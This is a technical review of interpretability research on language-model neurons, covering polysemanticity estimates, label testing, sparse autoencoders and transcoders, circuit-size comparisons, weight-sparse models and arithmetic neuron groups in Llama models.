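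He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more and more related things during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated strings. Under recursive generalization, each meaning developed from an earlier one, so a researcher can hope to find the connection. Under superposition, by contrast, meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one gives almost no clue to the others.

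Cammarata also reinterprets a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. In 2020, he and colleagues had described it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which both contain. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

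Some neurons may well track a single property that observers have not thought of. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. It would respond when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic. However, a clever observer can also find a theme in an unrelated mix of passages. One check would be to mix the passages that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same observer for a common theme. If the observer often finds one, then finding a theme for a real neuron is weak evidence that the model groups those inputs for that reason.

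Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions in a footnote, where he notes that the share of neurons with one job depends on layer depth, how many weak activations are counted, and what counts as one thing. He included the percentage because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

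### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The two figures differ in more than their dates, and a third helps to separate the differences. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
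| Share | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| Unit | neuron | neuron | pole |
| Coverage | all 307,200 neurons | 500 sampled neurons | preliminary audits |
| Criterion | an explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | one main meaning | one main job, with related offshoots allowed |

The model is the same, so the change from 1.7% to 70% reflects better tools and an easier criterion, in unknown proportions. A neuron with one main meaning, such as "legal language", would pass the 2026 criterion but fail the 2023 one if a short description of it predicted its activation on each word poorly. Sampling error is minor, at about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

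The change from 70% to 90% involves both a newer model and a different unit of counting. GPT-2's ungated neurons have only one strong pole, so counting neurons is roughly the same as counting poles. In Qwen, counting poles separates two functions that would otherwise be assigned to one neuron. The commentator thezvi writes in *I Can See Everything* that there was no "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7% to 90%. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 scoring to Qwen, or the 2026 criterion to both models with the same unit and range of activations.

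### Judging neurons by their role in circuits

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They argue that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on an arbitrary choice of what makes up one concept. They therefore judge a neuron mainly by the computations it takes part in, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

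For a given activation, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove it and how later parts of the model used the result. They then cluster these small circuits into modes. Two activations on very different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that had a much larger causal effect than the others. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

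This criterion is more relevant than Cammarata's for someone who wants to use neurons in circuits. But the companion doesn't confirm the essay's estimate, because "most neurons" is a weaker claim than 90% and a mode is not the same as a job. A rare mode can also matter a great deal in a particular experiment. On a set of prompts about tornadoes, patching would measure only the Colorado neuron's minor mode.

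NeuronScope, a labelling method, is based on the opposite assumption, that one description of a neuron is often not enough. It splits neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B into several meanings and describes each separately, much as ROTATE splits a neuron's weights into several vocabulary channels. This doesn't directly contradict the 90% estimate. The "do it yourself" neuron has one main job by Cammarata's standard, because its meanings are related, but a method that looks for distinct meanings could list three. Such a method will also tend to find more meanings than one that looks for what they share.

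For patching, the finer division is usually more useful. A task such as completing "DIY" engages a particular meaning of the neuron, and the researcher needs to know which, even if all the meanings have a common origin.

### How researchers test a label

A label is a hypothesis about when a neuron is active. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write labels after experimenting on the neurons, then tested the labels in several ways, including the following three.

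In the detection test, a judge model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy test, because almost no random text resembles a label such as "Colorado". Passages that resemble the label but don't activate the neuron would make it harder. Even at 95% accuracy, most of the passages that the judge expects to activate a neuron may not do so if the neuron rarely fires. For example, if a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge picks 95 passages correctly and 495 incorrectly, so only 16% of its picks are correct.

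In the simulation test, a model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers then ablate the neuron, substitute the predicted activations, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. On strong activations, the labels repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if an ablation raised the model's loss by 0.10 and restoration could repair at most 0.08, a label that repaired 0.058 would score 73% but leave 42% of the original damage. Simulation is a stricter test than detection because the predicted values have to repair the damage when they are put into the model.

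In the synthesis test, a model writes new text to match a neuron's label. Some of these texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the label describes something that activates the neuron, but not that the label is complete, because a label that covered only one of a neuron's two unrelated meanings would also pass.

Detection and simulation can expose a missing meaning, but only if the test passages include it. Omitting a meaning that accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong activations would lower a label's recall by at most about one percentage point, yet that meaning could account for every activation in a narrow task. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, starts from the related concern that interpretability was originally meant, in part, to anticipate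 behaviour in situations nobody had tested. A label's success on a standard corpus is limited evidence that it will work on text unlike that corpus.

### Why a good label may fail on weak activations

Researchers often label a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly, because those are the easiest to recognise. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic*. At weaker activations, it also responds to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technologies of the period.

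| Text | Typical activation | Occurrences | Activation × occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| Other voyages | 4 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Steam engines | 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The neuron has one meaning at a threshold of 8, two related meanings at a threshold of 3, and three at a threshold of 1. "The *Titanic*" is an excellent label for the strongest activations, but these account for only 7% of what the neuron writes to the residual stream. On a prompt about steam engines, the neuron could have a small but real effect that its label wouldn't explain.

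Correlation scores can hide this. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the label predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97 even though the label misses the weaker activation, because the one strong token determines almost the whole score.

Whether this matters depends on how much the model relies on weak activations. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts to zero at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The labels also described the strongest activations best. On this evidence, a label based on strong activations covers most of what a neuron contributes.

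That result comes from one model, and inneratom-ai tested how well it generalises across 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts. The study capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
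| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed nearly three times the share that Tigges and colleagues reported.

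The Gemma figure also suggests a limit on labels, because Gemma's weaker activations are hard to dismiss as noise. The strongest activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, make up 6% of the total. If Gemma 3 27B needs 21.5% of its activations, at least 72% of those it needs must be weaker. However, the percentiles come from a different model, a better selection method might need fewer activations, and the strongest 6% could still account for most of the influence.

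Part of the difference may come from the design of mixture-of-experts models. Tigges and colleagues counted 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose, and left a shared expert that runs on every token untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

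The router could also make neurons look cleaner than they are. It sends each expert only some tokens, so a neuron in that expert never processes most other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their selectivity came from the sorting rather than the neurons. inneratom-ai did not repeat the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The study measures sparsity and selectivity but does not directly measure how many meanings a neuron has. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

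Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in something quite different when it fires together with another neuron, and a label for either neuron alone wouldn't cover that, even if it was accurate.

### Labelling what a neuron writes

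A label based on the text that activates a neuron can also omit what the neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

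If a researcher patches this neuron on the Gospel question and the answer changes, the effect is real, but the automated description won't explain it. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output direction. Someone who looked up the tokens at the positive end of that direction would misidentify what the neuron promotes.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that an output direction keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. These results are encouraging for patching, because a neuron can affect the rest of the model only through its output direction. But the 1% figure covers only cases in which both concepts appear together, so many neurons could still be polysemantic across a corpus, adding one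 concept on some prompts and an unrelated one on others.

Labels that combine inputs and outputs have practical value. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their top passages, automated descriptions and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

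A patching study can reduce the risk of a wrong label by building the label from the task itself:

1. Record the sign and size of the neuron's activation on the task prompts. If the existing label comes from activations of 9 and the task produces 2, or −2, it may not apply.
2. Collect other passages in which the neuron has the same sign and a similar activation, and describe those.
3. Check which tokens the neuron promotes at that sign, and whether they fit the change in the output.
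4. Change the labelled property in the prompt while keeping everything else the same, then do the reverse.

In the invented layer, the fourth step would reveal the mistake. Replacing the English baseball prompt with an English prompt on a neutral topic moves neuron 1 from −0.5 to 0. Both prompts are in English, so "French" cannot be the reason the neuron affects the baseball question.

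## Neurons compared with learned features as units of a circuit

In the invented layer, baseball corresponds to the direction (−0.5, 0.87) rather than to any single neuron. Researchers often search for such directions by training a second network on a model's activations, then build circuits from the features it learns instead of from neurons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits of about the same size as feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, although feature circuits had seemed far smaller for years.

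### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$, such as an MLP layer's output at one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, each $v_i$ is a fixed unit vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimises the squared size of this error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero.

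An SAE for the invented layer could use the directions for French, baseball and contracts in both its encoder and its decoder, with no biases. It would reproduce the activations exactly on text with only one of these features. But on French text about baseball, the French and baseball features would each have a value of only 0.5, so the SAE's output would be (0.25, 0.43), half of the true activations. If a circuit contained only the features, the rest of the model would run on the wrong input.

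In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, the reconstruction error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They keep this error in the circuit as an extra node so that the decomposition stays exact, but the node has no interpretation.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature, such as programming, with several narrower ones, such as JavaScript and Python. The number of nodes in a feature circuit can therefore depend on the dictionary's size.

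Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). On "short", both features should be active at 1, for a total of 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", though it still activates on other words that start with S. A researcher who ablates it on "short" sees no effect and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. Arora and colleagues note that splitting and absorption make learned features polysemantic too.

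### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the layer wrote, but not how the layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is usually a combination of very many neurons. Tracing it back through the layer means accounting for all of them and their nonlinearities. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole layer. It reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output through a wider, sparser hidden layer:

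$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

At the same token, and ignoring normalisation, an earlier feature's contribution to a later feature's input is its activation times the dot product between its output direction and the later feature's input direction. This dot product is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.6, the earlier feature contributes 1.2 when its activation is 2 and 3 when its activation is 5. Researchers can also interpret some features from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct connections included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

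Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse and faithful as SAEs. In a blind comparison of features from Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer without using its original neurons. Two networks can produce the same output through different computations, so a good imitation is weaker evidence about the mechanism than an intervention on the neurons. A large dot product between two features' vectors can also be misleading. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that features share a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features, so even a perfect set of features would have "interference weights", which can link two features that never occur together in real text.

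In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Researchers at Anthropic used this design in 2025 to trace circuits in the company's models. The design shortens the circuit graph because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

A cross-layer transcoder can also remove steps that the model takes. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it computes "Texas" in an early layer and "Austin" in a later one. The transcoder's Dallas feature could instead write "Austin" directly into the later layer. This would give the right answer with fewer active features, but it would omit the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model of Boolean logic whose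 true circuit is known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single steps. A toy model can't show how often this happens in language models.

### Building features from groups of neurons

A method from Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, stays closer to the model's own neurons. It collects one layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximates it as a product:

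$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column, so the groups stay small. $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in each token. These amounts can't be negative, but the weights in $Z$ can, which suits neurons whose activations take either sign.

For example, suppose one feature gives three neurons the weights (1, 1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1, 1). If a token's activations are (2, 5, 3), they equal 2 times the first feature plus 3 times the second. The middle neuron is part of both features, so the factorisation splits its activation of 5 into 2 from the first and 3 from the second. Each feature's weights form a column of $Z$, and multiplying that column by the down-projection gives the direction that the feature writes to the residual stream.

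Shafran and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. A language model described each feature and wrote sentences to match the description. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to these sentences than to neutral ones, a result similar to or better than that of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In Llama and Gemma, amplifying the features steered the models' text towards the described concept more effectively than amplifying SAE features did. The new features often matched a supervised method that computes a direction from labelled examples.

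The features for the seven weekdays shared a core of neurons, and each also had its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large with the prompt "I think that". Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. A core neuron therefore has a clear role, but a label such as "Monday" would be too narrow for it.

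The experiments used at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than a typical SAE has, and it isn't known how well the method works with thousands. The product $ZY$ is only an approximation, so this method also has a reconstruction error. Shafran and colleagues tested detection and steering but didn't build circuits from the features.

### The agreement comparison in Llama and Gemma

Arora and colleagues directly compared neurons with SAE features as circuit nodes. They used the Llama 3.1 8B base model and four types of sentence, each with a counterpart that requires the other verb form.

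| Sentence type | Original | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

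The nodes in a circuit were either coordinates of the MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs or residual stream, or SAE features for the last three of these. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each had eight times as many features as its input had coordinates. For each type of node, the researchers scored every node on 300 training pairs and took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then replaced the other nodes with their average activations and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes.

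With ten-step integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed this gap, reaching near-perfect scores with about 200 neurons. A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million neuron nodes in this model, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them. RelP also slightly improved circuits of SAE features from MLP outputs, but not those from the residual stream.

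The distribution of scores helps explain the factor of 100. The scores of MLP activations were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The top neurons were also distributed fairly evenly over the layers, while the top coordinates of the MLP outputs were mostly in the last two layers.

Arora and colleagues repeated the test with unpaired data, scoring each node on the original sentences alone and using zero as the baseline instead of the activation on the counterpart. MLP activations again needed much smaller circuits than the other representations, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The order was the same when they set the excluded nodes to zero instead of to their averages. The metric still compared the right verb form with the wrong one, so the researcher no longer needs matched sentences but must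 still know which contrast to look for.

The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs also holds in Gemma 2, though the reported results are less detailed. In Gemma 2 2B, activation circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits and came close to SAE circuits, whether the SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. In Gemma 2 9B, Arora and colleagues describe the activation circuits as substantially sparser than the output circuits and competitive with SAEs, but give no ratio. They don't mention RelP in this part, and they report no neuron counts for either model, so the figure of 200 neurons is supported only in Llama.

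### Why earlier comparisons favoured learned features

In 2024, Marks and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But they used "neuron" for any coordinate of the layer outputs and the residual stream. Those vectors have no privileged basis, so the comparison didn't include MLP neurons in the sense used here.

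They also scored nodes with integrated gradients rather than RelP. But the benefit of RelP is not limited to neurons. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on the same model, it improved both neuron circuits and feature circuits that had no error nodes for attention and MLP layers.

Error nodes make it hard to compare circuits by counting nodes, because each one stands for a whole vector of leftover activation. Marks and colleagues warn that an error node can't be fairly compared with a neuron. When they removed the residual stream errors from their feature circuits, performance fell severely. Arora and colleagues also allowed error nodes in the SAE circuits. One such node in Llama can contain 4,096 numbers, so counting it as a single node makes those circuits look smaller than they are.

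However, the benchmark didn't include transcoders or SAEs trained directly on MLP activations. The results therefore show that neurons can match a standard set of SAEs, but not that they match the best possible learned features.

### What a small circuit leaves unexplained

Subject-verb agreement is an easy case because grammatical number has only two values here and the test sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences. A task that combines many facts could need far more neurons.

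In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that the result isn't limited to these templates or to Llama. They used RelP to study agreement in Pythia-1B and found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main agreement signal. The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on examples from Wikipedia. Pythia's neurons are ungated, so a small circuit doesn't require the gated MLPs that Arora and colleagues suggest may help models stay sparse.

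Yao and colleagues also found that the circuit's size changed during training while the model's behaviour stayed fairly stable. They counted the neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on two measures of causal effect. The count was 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. A neuron count therefore describes only one checkpoint, and a difference in counts between two models may not be due to their architecture.

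A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues examined the labels in a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Some neurons were obviously related to the task, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. But another high-scoring neuron at the subject had an automated label about chemical production.

A neuron's label can be misleading. One label refers to specific names, but the passages that activate the neuron contain joined phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", which take a plural verb. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the earlier Pythia-70M study, people rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Because that study used layer outputs, its ratings don't establish whether features are also more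 interpretable than MLP neurons, and this can't be inferred from equal circuit size.

### Training a new model for legible circuits

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

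For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as many nodes as possible, replacing their activations with averages, while keeping the error on the task below a target. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

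1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark.

Researchers can use a circuit this explicit to predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

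*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim from nodes to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike the weights of Pythia-70M, a dense model.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

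A newly trained sparse model does not directly explain an existing dense one, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

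Drori (2026) questioned the pruning method in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when". The circuit was more than 95% accurate, although the model had never learned such a rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

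In another test, the prompts contained two names and the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. Drori pruned only on prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have used a different method.

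Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. These experiments set removed nodes to zero, and Drori thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also be larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing the pronoun.

A commenter on Drori's post suspects, but hasn't checked, that recent work on neurons has a similar problem. If one excluded node adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the difference unchanged, and the circuit looks complete without them. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their attribution scores rather than searching for the set with the best result, which makes such cancellation less likely. The commenter recommends a stricter test that removes random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the excluded nodes, so that opposing effects no longer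 cancel.

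## Neuron groups that have been found, and how much behaviour they explain

Researchers have worked out what some groups of neurons do, and most of the best-documented groups come from Meta's Llama 3 models. Three studies started from a task, such as arithmetic, and looked for the neurons responsible for it. Shilov and colleagues instead started from ten million ordinary prompts and looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together. They also give a first estimate of how much of a model's behaviour such groups account for.

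### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It describes Llama 3 8B in most detail and reports similar results for the others. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

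The researchers then patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total. When they replaced the other neurons in these layers with their averages, the model could still do the arithmetic. Each operation has its own set of 3,200 neurons. On average, 54% of the neurons in any two sets combined belong to both.

Many of the neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it ends in a certain digit, or when the two numbers are equal. No single pattern identifies the answer, but several together can. Suppose three invented neurons respond to "226 − 68 =", and each adds 1 to the scores of some numbers:

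- everything from 150 to 180;
- everything from 100 to 160;
- everything that ends in 8.

Only 158 gets all three points, while near misses such as 155 and 168 get two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure like the column subtraction that children learn.

An automatic test matched neurons to heuristics. If a heuristic applied to 1,000 prompts, the test took the 1,000 prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and counted a match if the heuristic applied to at least 60% of them. By this standard, 91% of the selected neurons matched at least one heuristic. But the test is much easier to pass for broad heuristics. For example, "the first number is even" applies to half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would reach about 50% by chance.

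The ablations are better evidence. Setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy fell further when the researchers removed neurons for several heuristics that applied to the same prompt, but far less when they removed the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

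On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong than to the ones it got right, so a shortage of applicable heuristics doesn't seem to explain its mistakes. But the neurons' combined effect in favour of the right answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong. All four models represent a number like 226 as a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits, as Gemma does, might calculate differently.

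### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe a much smaller group of neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums. Llama answers the August question by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six places around it.

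Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for directions that carry the sum, such that copying only those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer predictably. At layer 18, copying them from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. Copying them from a question about months into a plain sum produced the number 14. The model often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, but 63% of transfers from such questions produced the correct sum.

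The researchers looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write mainly in these directions. They chose the threshold by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for addition. These 28 included every neuron found for months, weekdays and hours, except one for hours.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period $T$ represents a sum $n$ as a point on a circle:

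$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

For 18 + 4 = 22, the group with period 10 points to 72 degrees, as it would for an answer of 2, 12 or 32. The group with period 20 points to 36 degrees, as it would for 2, 42 or 62. Each extra period rules out more candidates, and the short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd from even, probability moved to answers next to the correct one.

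Gated MLPs are well suited to combining two numbers. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use the gate mainly for one number and the second reading mainly for the other. For instance, neuron 8,887's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second reading responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The product of the two is large only when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00".

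The main ablations changed only the layer 18 MLP. For the first three tasks, the table covers questions that add at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

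The results depend on how the question is worded. On a version about the time of a flight, the intact model got 39% right. It got 20% right with only the 28 neurons kept, and 23% with those neurons removed. In plain addition, the model with only the 28 neurons made most of its errors on sums of two large numbers, so the group probably lacks some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues have not worked out how the model turns 14 into February, and they don't assume that other models add in the same way.

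The two accounts of arithmetic are compatible, because a neuron that responds to sums with a particular remainder after division by 10 is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition. The totals of 3,200 and 28 neurons are not directly comparable, however, because Nikankin and colleagues replaced the unselected neurons in 16 layers at once, while Feucht and colleagues did so in one layer and let the other 31 run normally.

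### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a question with an intermediate step. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. They selected 23 of these neurons that had meaningful automated labels and sorted them into six clusters.

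| Cluster | Neurons | Examples of what the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | places in Texas, mainly Houston for one neuron |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
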